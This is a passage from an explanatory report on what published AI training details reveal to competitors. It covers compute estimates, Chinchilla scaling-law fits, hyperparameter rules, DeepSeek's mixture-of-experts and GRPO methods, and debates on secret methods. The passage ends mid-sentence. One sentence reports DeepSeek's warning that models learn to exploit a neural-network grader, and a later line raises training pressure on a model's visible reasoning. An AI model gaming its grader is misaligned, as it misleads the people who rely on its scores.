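Publishing a total reveals only what outsiders did not already know. Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,700 models and fills many of the gaps with its own estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how it estimates computation, model size and dataset size when developers do not report them clearly. Epoch AI also labels its confidence in each estimate. Its *Changelog* records that it now defines those labels by 90 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges it thinks have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

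Epoch AI estimates a company's total computing capacity from the power it draws. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. It divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and converts the result into an equivalent number of H100s. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

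Epoch AI checked this result against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of that year by the hourly rental price of a chip gives 1.64 million H100s, with a range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000, though their ranges overlapped.

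Anthropic has not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in the comparison. Satellite images of large data centres provide another check, because they show cooling equipment and electrical substations, which indicate how much power a site can use. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

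The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but the memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025.

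| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The top of the range for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, a much wider range than SpaceXAI's. Google owns a very large number of chips, but outsiders cannot see how it divides them among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

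Estimates of a company's total computing cover much more than its final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. An outsider who knows how many chips a run used must still estimate how long it lasted. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months, with a range of about 6 to 14 months, are not worthwhile, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods.

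OpenAI, for example, announced that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. Suppose that 100,000 of them were Nvidia GB200s, which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100s each, and that they ran for one to nine months at 20 to 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed. The total would then lie between 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, an 18-fold range. On these assumptions, an outsider could be confident that the run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the range is too wide to work out the number of tokens or the utilisation.

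An outsider can also estimate a model's active parameters from its price and how fast it generates text. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and the chips must also read those parameters from memory, so a model with fewer of them is cheaper and faster to run. Comparing a closed model with open ones of known size therefore gives a rough estimate of its active parameters. However, the price includes an unknown profit margin, and the speed depends on the chips and on how many users share them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also notes that a model trained to predict several tokens at once can use that ability to generate text faster, which would make it look smaller than it is. If the estimate of active parameters is twice the true number, the first equation gives half the true number of training tokens.

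### What no set of totals reveals

Every token counts the same in the first equation, so a page of spam adds as much computation as an equally long page from a carefully chosen textbook. DeepSeek describes its 14.8 trillion tokens as diverse and high-quality, but a competitor could match that number and every other total in the report using worse text, and end up with a worse model.

The totals also reveal very little about post-training. DeepSeek reports 5,000 chip-hours for this stage, less than 0.2 per cent of the time for the whole run. Yet it used the stage to transfer reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours do not include the computation used to build that model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that FLOP totals generally leave out such help from a stronger model, as well as the computation used for synthetic data and for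 reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A competitor could not learn from any total which tasks the developer set or how it graded them.

Reinforcement learning also makes the first equation less reliable. When a model attempts a task, it performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, and only the later training step needs the full six. The figure requested for the Transparency Index combines the computation of all stages. If reinforcement learning accounted for 40 per cent of that total and a competitor attributed all of it to pre-training, the competitor would overestimate the pre-training tokens by two-thirds. As developers use more computation for reinforcement learning, a combined total becomes less useful for estimating the amount of training data.

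Published totals also don't show which experiments failed. DeepSeek calculates a training cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and says this excludes earlier research and trials of architectures, methods and data. Knowing which of those trials failed could save a competitor from repeating them. Even if a developer reported the computation for all its experiments, that would show only how much they used.

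Developers also disagree about what belongs in a total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two earlier sets of open guidelines on measuring cost and computation, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, and no settled answer on which activities to count. A competitor comparing two developers' totals may therefore mistake a difference in accounting for one in efficiency.

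### Where combining figures does reveal something

Google's concern is most justified when a developer publishes a breakdown of its data along with its totals. Suppose a competitor estimates from the computation and active parameters that a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the developer's data summary gives the share of computer code as 30 per cent. The competitor can then work out that the developer used 4.5 trillion tokens of code, which it could not do from the percentage alone. If it has found only 1.5 trillion usable tokens of code on the public web, it can infer that the developer repeated its code several times, generated more or obtained a private supply.

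Developers also rely on expensive experiments to choose sparsity, the proportion of parameters active for each token. A competitor that calculates it from the totals can begin its own tests near the developer's choice and skip some of them. This saves more when the choice is unusual. DeepSeek's ratio of one in 18 is already public, so a developer with a similar ratio would reveal little by publishing its totals. The competitor would still have to design the sub-networks and spread the work evenly among them, a problem for which DeepSeek devised its own method.

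Utilisation is most informative when it is unexpectedly high. A competitor that calculated 60 per cent for a developer using the same chips would know that a large saving was possible and might assign engineers to look for it. The developer could prevent this calculation by keeping its chip-hours confidential, and could still publish its total computation.

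## Scaling-law fits and rules for choosing hyperparameters

A competitor can work out what DeepSeek built from its totals, but not why it chose that model size, amount of text or learning rate. Developers make such choices with scaling-law fits. A reliable fit saves a developer test runs. It also prevents them from spending the main budget on a model that is too large or too small for the amount of training text, which could waste even more.

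### The Chinchilla equation

The best-known fit comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They recorded each model's final loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, and fitted this equation to the results:

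Loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. The terms with N and D are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

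A developer with a fixed budget of computation, C, has to trade one penalty against the other, because C is about 6 × N × D. Making the model 1 per cent larger means training it on about 1 per cent less text. The change cuts the size penalty by α per cent and raises the data penalty by β per cent, so the best split is the point where the gain equals the loss:

α × A/N<sup>α</sup> = β × B/D<sup>β</sup>

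Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives the best model size:

N = G × (C/6)<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>, where G = (αA/βB)<sup>1/(α+β)</sup>

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of the compute budget. A developer with 100 times the compute should then train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

DeepMind had spent 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on an earlier model called Gopher. The most reliable published constants, from a 2024 correction, are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponent is about 0.5126, so the best use of Gopher's budget was to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. Its size penalty would be 0.081, its data penalty 0.077 and its loss 1.97.

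Gopher actually had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the equation gives a loss of 2.00. The difference in loss is small, but a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached 2.00 with about half of Gopher's computation. The equation would therefore have given a developer about to copy Gopher's proportions a compute multiplier of about two.

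### Two published fits that misled people

DeepMind built Gopher that way partly because of an earlier fit. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers did the same, and several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

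Hoffmann and colleagues traced the bad advice partly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team planned every run for the same length and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Most of the team's models were also very small. To test the new advice, DeepMind used the same amount of compute as it had for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run.

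Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the Chinchilla paper also had a fault: its equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. They had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's size and computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. The equation they fitted to these points agreed with Chinchilla's ratio.

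They found two causes. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run. Anyone who applied the different sets of constants to Gopher's budget would have planned very different models:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
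|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| As fitted in 2022, before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| As corrected in 2024 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The error did not affect Chinchilla itself, because the model's ratio of model size to training data matched the results of two other methods in the paper, which compare runs more directly. The corrected equation implies that a team relying on the printed constants would have wasted about a fifth of its computation, or $20 million on a $100 million run, though its model would also have been smaller and cost less to use.

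A developer that wants to keep a fit secret may reveal it by publishing a detailed chart of its small runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments in the public source file of DeepMind's paper, but they needed only the chart to calculate replacements. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since automated this kind of recovery and confirmed that DeepMind had greatly overstated the precision of its result.

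### Why a fit travels badly

Even correct constants apply only to the data and architecture that produced them. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek found the best ratio of tokens to parameters to be lower for higher-quality text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that clear laws exist only for how loss depends on model size and the amount of text, when the text comes from one fixed source and the loss is measured on that same kind of text.

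The best split of a training budget between model size and data also matters less than it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. Yandex, the Russian technology company, trained a model with about 3 billion active parameters on 17.5 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per active parameter. A competitor could still use a fit to calculate how much performance it would lose by building a smaller model, but the fit's constants would have to stay accurate far outside the range of the runs that produced them.

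A developer's own constants would therefore be most useful to a competitor that also had its data mixture and architecture.

### Rules for learning rates and batch sizes

A learning rate that is too high can make training collapse, and one that is too low wastes computation. The best rate for a small test model is usually wrong for the full-size model, so developers need a rule for adjusting it.

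One way is to change the model so that the best setting stays the same as the model grows. In a wider network each neuron adds up more inputs, so adjusting every parameter by the same amount has a bigger effect on the result. Yang, Hu and colleagues addressed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with maximal update parametrisation, or µP. It rescales the network's starting values, its adjustments and part of its attention calculation (which relates tokens to one another) according to width. The best learning rate for a small model is then also the best for a large one, as *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) explains. However, developers can't use µP to work out how to change the rate for a longer run or which batch size to use.

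Another way to choose hyperparameters is to fit a formula, as DeepSeek did in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM, an early model. In DeepSeek's formulas, the learning rate falls with computation to the power of 0.125, and the batch size grows with computation to the power of 0.327. With ten times the computation, the learning rate is therefore a quarter lower and the batch about twice as large.

The Chinese developer StepFun ran a much bigger study. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and arrived at these rules:

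Learning rate = 1.79 × N<sup>−0.713</sup> × D<sup>0.307</sup>

Batch size = 0.58 × D<sup>0.571</sup>

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, StepFun's formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. StepFun left this case out of the fit and searched for the best settings by brute force. The formulas' settings gave a loss within 0.1 per cent of the best, and DeepSeek's gave one within 0.9 per cent. This gap matters because, at Gopher's budget, the corrected Chinchilla equation implies that lowering the loss by 1 per cent takes about twice the computation.

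StepFun's study used nearly a million H800 GPU-hours, more than a third of what DeepSeek needed to pre-train V3. By publishing the rules, StepFun spared everyone else that computation, if the rules work for their models. StepFun found that the rules held for mixture-of-experts models and for text that was more than half computer code. But the models in the fit had at most 1 billion parameters, and *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that the formula predicts only the peak learning rate, under one fixed schedule for raising and lowering it.

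Poolside, which makes coding models, published a rather different formula in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026):

Learning rate = 10<sup>4.488</sup> × N<sup>−0.4639</sup> × D<sup>−0.2661</sup>

A developer that doubled its training tokens would raise the learning rate by 24 per cent under StepFun's rule and cut it by 17 per cent under Poolside's. The rules differ partly because StepFun let the batch size grow with the data, while Poolside held it at 8 million tokens and told readers to correct for other sizes. The two companies also used different optimisers, the procedures that turn measured errors into adjustments to the model.

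Some regularities seem to carry over between training setups. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate was proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power of −0.32, the same exponent that earlier researchers had measured with a different optimiser, architecture and dataset. A developer that borrowed the exponent would still have to measure the constant of proportionality.

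### What happened when Yandex tried a published formula

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Poolside's formula with Yandex's own experiments. For Yandex's planned batch size, Poolside's formula gave a learning rate of 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which Yandex doubled to allow for a different schedule. Yandex's own fit gave 5.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

Yandex appears to have misread the formula. Its figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> comes from using the model's 80 billion total parameters, but Poolside defines N as active parameters. With 3 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or twice that after Yandex's adjustment. A capable team seems to have got an answer nearly five times too low even though the formula was public and clearly defined.

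Yandex's own fit was unreliable too. When Yandex halved the recommended batch size and recalculated the learning rate, the model did better on ten benchmarks and worse on only one. The cause seemed to be the text used to measure the loss. Ranking models by their loss on ordinary training documents had only 42 per cent agreement with ranking them by benchmark score, while ranking them by their loss on a selected set of code had 94 per cent. After switching to better test material, Yandex raised its learning-rate estimate to 8.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, give or take 25 per cent. It also had to develop a way to stop the model's internal values from growing out of control at that rate.

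If Yandex had published only its first set of constants, a competitor using them would have copied a mistake. The advice about which text to use for measuring loss is probably more useful than the constants, and it applies to other developers' models.

### Fits for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different equation, because developers usually measure its success by the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

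Pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/computation)<sup>steepness</sup>)

The ceiling is the pass rate that a method would approach with unlimited computation, and the midpoint is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The researchers, several of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods for training models on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

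Such a curve is useful mainly for choosing between methods. Some methods that did well in short runs had low ceilings and fell behind in long ones. Others changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling. Doing the last step of the model's calculation with more precise numbers took little extra compute and raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A competitor that read the paper could adopt this change without fitting any curves, so in this case the findings would be more useful to it than the constants.

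Later work has made the curves look less dependable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-curve and a simpler curve that never levels off both fitted the data almost perfectly. The curves' predictions were reliable up to twice the computation for mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the computation and concluded that no such law holds for every kind of task.

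Pre-training fits can extrapolate much further than reinforcement learning fits. Delphi, an open project, announced in advance a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and used 300 times less computation than training the model, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. A reinforcement learning fit therefore saves a competitor less computation, because the competitor must complete a much larger share of a run before the fit can predict the rest.

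### How much published settings save

The only direct estimate of how much a replicator saves by knowing the hyperparameters comes from Ben Cottier, who was at the research group Rethink Priorities when he studied how models similar to GPT-3 spread. In 2022 he judged that publishing all the hyperparameters of such a model saves a replicator 8 per cent of the total compute cost, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent. For GPT-3, that came to about $440,000.

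Cottier first estimated the share of computation that developers spend on finding good settings. He guessed 35 per cent, but a researcher who had trained large models at a company told him it was perhaps 10 per cent. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own and got 16 per cent. He then halved the result, because a replicator without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other published models.

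The estimate rests on one interview and one person's judgement, but a real case supports it. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, based the settings of its model GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to run its own search at that size. Cottier's best guess was that this shortened the project by two weeks, with a range of zero to six. The GPT-3 paper was unusually helpful because it listed settings for eight model sizes, which was almost as useful as a formula.

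The percentage could be higher today. IBM attributed a fifth of the cost of its Granite 3 8B model to hyperparameter searches, a little more than Cottier's 16 per cent. Recent models also have more settings to get wrong, such as how to spread work among sub-networks. Poolside and Yandex both had to deal with unstable training. Even if the percentage is still 8 per cent, that comes to $80 million on a $1 billion run.

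There are better reasons to think the percentage has fallen. Cottier halved his figure to allow for other public settings, and a replicator now has far more of them, including µP and StepFun's formula. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) offers a way to fit a new formula with less compute. Small errors also do little harm, since Li and colleagues found the loss stays nearly flat close to the best settings. And a team that uses a different optimiser or dataset has to repeat much of the search anyway. For a model of standard design, the saving is probably now in the lower half of Cottier's range. A leading developer's settings for a new architecture could save a replicator more, because no public formula would cover them.

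### Whether a developer could have seen a capability coming

Outsiders have one strong reason to want a scaling-law fit. If a developer releases a model that turns out to be far better at hacking than its predecessor, regulators will ask whether the developer should have expected this, and a forecast fitted to small runs would help answer that question.

A loss equation is not enough to predict a model's abilities, because loss falls smoothly with scale but abilities often change unevenly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. Across 66 tasks, standard S-shaped fits missed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and a neural network trained on the records of other models cut the error to 2.0. These are good results for ordinary tests,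 but an average can hide a large error on a dangerous ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training adds to the uncertainty, because models with similar amounts of computation can end up with very different abilities.

A regulator would learn more from a forecast of specific abilities that the developer wrote before the main run. It could compare the forecast with the finished model's scores without needing the constants. Delphi's forecasts cover standard tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training details in 2023, but reported in the same document that it had predicted some of the model's performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. A developer could give a regulator this kind of forecast in confidence and publish it after releasing the model. Competitors would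 learn how well the developer predicts its models' abilities, but not how to build the models.

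## Architecture and reinforcement learning methods

A scaling-law fit helps a developer tune an existing design, but a better design or a better way of training a model to reason can be worth more. People in the industry call such methods "secret sauce" when they are unpublished, and they disagree about how much of it the leading companies have. DeepSeek has published two such methods in enough detail to show what a competitor gains from reading about them.

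### A mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step relates the token to others in the passage, and then a feed-forward network processes the token on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many independent networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains.

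Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The model represents a token as a list of numbers. The router compares this list with a learned list for each expert and gives the expert a score between 0 and 1. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, so that the resulting weights add up to one. The layer then calculates:

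Output = token + shared expert's result + sum of (weight × result) for the eight chosen experts

If the router chose only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. The model doesn't run the other experts for that token, so only a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are active at a time.

A router can keep choosing the same few experts, so that the rest learn little and their chips are underused. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a different method. DeepSeek adds an adjustment to each expert's score, then lowers it slightly after any training step in which the expert had too many tokens and raises it slightly when the expert had too few. The adjustment affects only which experts the router selects, and the weights on their outputs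 still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

A competitor can copy the equations and the balancing rule directly, but not the training data, and it still has hard engineering to do. The experts sit on many different chips, so tokens constantly travel between them, and a slow network can cancel the savings. DeepSeek published a schedule for handling this traffic, but a team still has to write its own software and make it run well on its own chips.

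Mixture-of-experts models can save a great deal of computation. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared them with "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Dense models needed at least six times as much computation to match the performance of some mixture-of-experts designs. The advantage depended mainly on how small a share of the parameters was active, and it grew with the amount of computation used in training. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also cites large trials in which mixture-of-experts models matched or beat dense ones with equal or less computation per token. But the basic design is now common knowledge, so a developer reveals almost nothing by confirming that it uses it, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

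### Group relative policy optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a developer needs a baseline to judge each attempt against. A correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong should count for more than a correct answer to an easy one. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets this baseline by training a second network to predict the model's score. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this network can add substantially to the cost, since developers must train and maintain it alongside the model.

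DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question many times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline:

Advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy keep the model from changing too fast.

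If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for difficult problems and mentions a later method that discards such questions. A developer therefore needs questions that its own model can solve some of the time, and the formula doesn't supply them.

DeepSeek applied GRPO on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), raising the pre-trained V3 model's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Competitors can copy the formula, the rules for scoring answers and most of the settings, including the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the maximum answer length.

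Competitors have to build the tasks and graders themselves. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests. It had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests, used correct solutions to weed out invalid tests, and then chose the ones that caught wrong solutions. A competitor can repeat this procedure, but DeepSeek's paper doesn't contain the finished tests. Competitors also need infrastructure that can check attempts quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took so long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at that work.

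DeepSeek concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. Comparisons of the algorithms support this. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a small model trained on arithmetic puzzles scored 0.575 with GRPO and 0.567 with PPO. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) calls GRPO a "de facto standard" for teaching models to reason, but Khatri and colleagues list several published successors that beat it, including one that brings back PPO's second network.

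The more valuable finding in the R1 paper was probably that a model could learn to reason from automatically checked answers, without human examples to imitate. DeepSeek also warned that models learn to exploit a neural network used as a grader. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the first version of the R1 paper described two failed approaches. Findings like these fit in a few sentences and could save a competitor months of work.

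### How much of a model's performance is secret sauce

The best attempt to measure the advantage comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training computation of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

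Log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared, and the company effect captures whatever made one developer's models consistently better than expected from their computation. Ten times the computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a company effect of 0.79 is equivalent to a compute multiplier of ten.

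Computation explained 32 per cent of the differences in performance across the whole sample. Company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent in the two main samples and up to 34 per cent in narrower ones. Shared progress between the first and last periods corresponded to a multiplier of 7.5. Microsoft had the largest company multiplier the researchers highlight, about 60 relative to small developers, while DeepSeek's was 2.3. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

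Computation mattered most for the best models. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last. Extra computation added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and company effects added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was also less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to computation.

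This comparison understates how much a method would help a direct competitor. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2, and any method looks minor beside a gap that large. The gap is much smaller between companies competing at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of five leading developers differed by less than a factor of three at the end of 2025. Among them, a method that cut the computation needed to a third would matter as much as the entire difference in computing capacity.

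The estimates are also weakest for the companies of most interest. The multiplier for OpenAI is about ten, but its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.2 to 550, so the data can't show whether OpenAI had any advantage. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek aren't statistically significant either. Outsiders had to estimate how much computation many closed models used, but Mertens and colleagues found that computation still dominated when they left out the most uncertain estimates.

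"Secret sauce" in this study also covers much more than architecture and algorithms. It includes better data, engineering skill and the use of larger "teacher" models, whose computation the researchers don't count. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. The study also leaves out reasoning models, for which reinforcement learning matters most.

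### What a method costs to discover

A secret protects a company for longer if others would struggle to discover it independently. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the computation behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Nine needed negligible computation, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a model.

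Translated into chip time at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, and at the same rental price of $2 an hour, most of the totals are small:

| Innovation | Computation (FLOP) | Time on one H800 chip | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 32 hours | $65 |
| DeepSeek's balancing rule for experts | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2,200 hours | $4,500 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 96,000 hours | $190,000 |

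Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But the computation that new innovations require has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

These totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at full scale, so a team starting from nothing would need far more. A team that reads the finished paper avoids most of that extra work because it already knows which idea works. The catalogue also excludes closed companies and everything done after pre-training, but it shows that a chip shortage would not have kept most competitors from finding these particular methods.

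### Whether methods are worth protecting

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, sets out five levels of protection for such methods. At the second level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it gives projects codewords and monitors what passes between them. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states, and involves isolated buildings, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. The researchers examine what protecting a method would require, and take no position on which methods deserve protection.

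They argue that stealing a method is serious because it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while a stolen model is a single product. Methods are also harder to contain than weights, which can stay on a guarded server. A method exists in code, documents and people's heads, and someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer in one overheard phone call. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties.

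A thief would still need chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe, but could sell it to someone who has them. Publishing training details mainly helps well-funded developers. Methods applied after pre-training are an exception and may deserve more care before publication, because small teams can use them cheaply to improve models that anyone can download.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck (2026) doubts that AI companies have many valuable secret methods. Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the developers of closed models also had much better methods, the gap should be wider. Buck guesses that a job inside a leading company would be about as informative for safety work as seeing 2.5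 months into the future, and considers algorithms and architecture the least important part of what insiders know.

Buck concedes in a footnote that open models probably learned a good deal from the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation. If so, the open models' abilities make their developers' methods look better than they are. DeepSeek, for example, reports that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not add them on purpose. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers gets some of the benefit of the methods behind that model without learning what they are. Distillation therefore weakens Buck's evidence, but it also means that keeping a method secret while selling access to the model protects a company less than it might hope.

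RAND considers what a method is worth to a thief and Buck considers what it is worth to a safety researcher, so they disagree less than they seem to. Buck also gives examples of secrets that mattered for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic knew of the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, and OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Publishing a new method that important is hazardous while few competitors have it, but much less so after a year or two. Describing GRPO or a standard mixture-of-experts layer now carries almost no risk. The hardest cases are new reinforcement learning methods, which neither Mertens and colleagues nor Barnett measured.

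### What an auditor needs to know about a reward

An auditor checking a safety claim rarely needs to know how a router chooses experts. Buck thinks no publicly known change in architecture since the first GPT model has been important for understanding whether AI systems will behave as intended. But Buck does want to know how companies combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capability, and whether training puts pressure on a model's visible reasoning.

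DeepSeek's account of R1 is a good example of what a developer can disclose. It explains which part of the model's output each reward was computed from:

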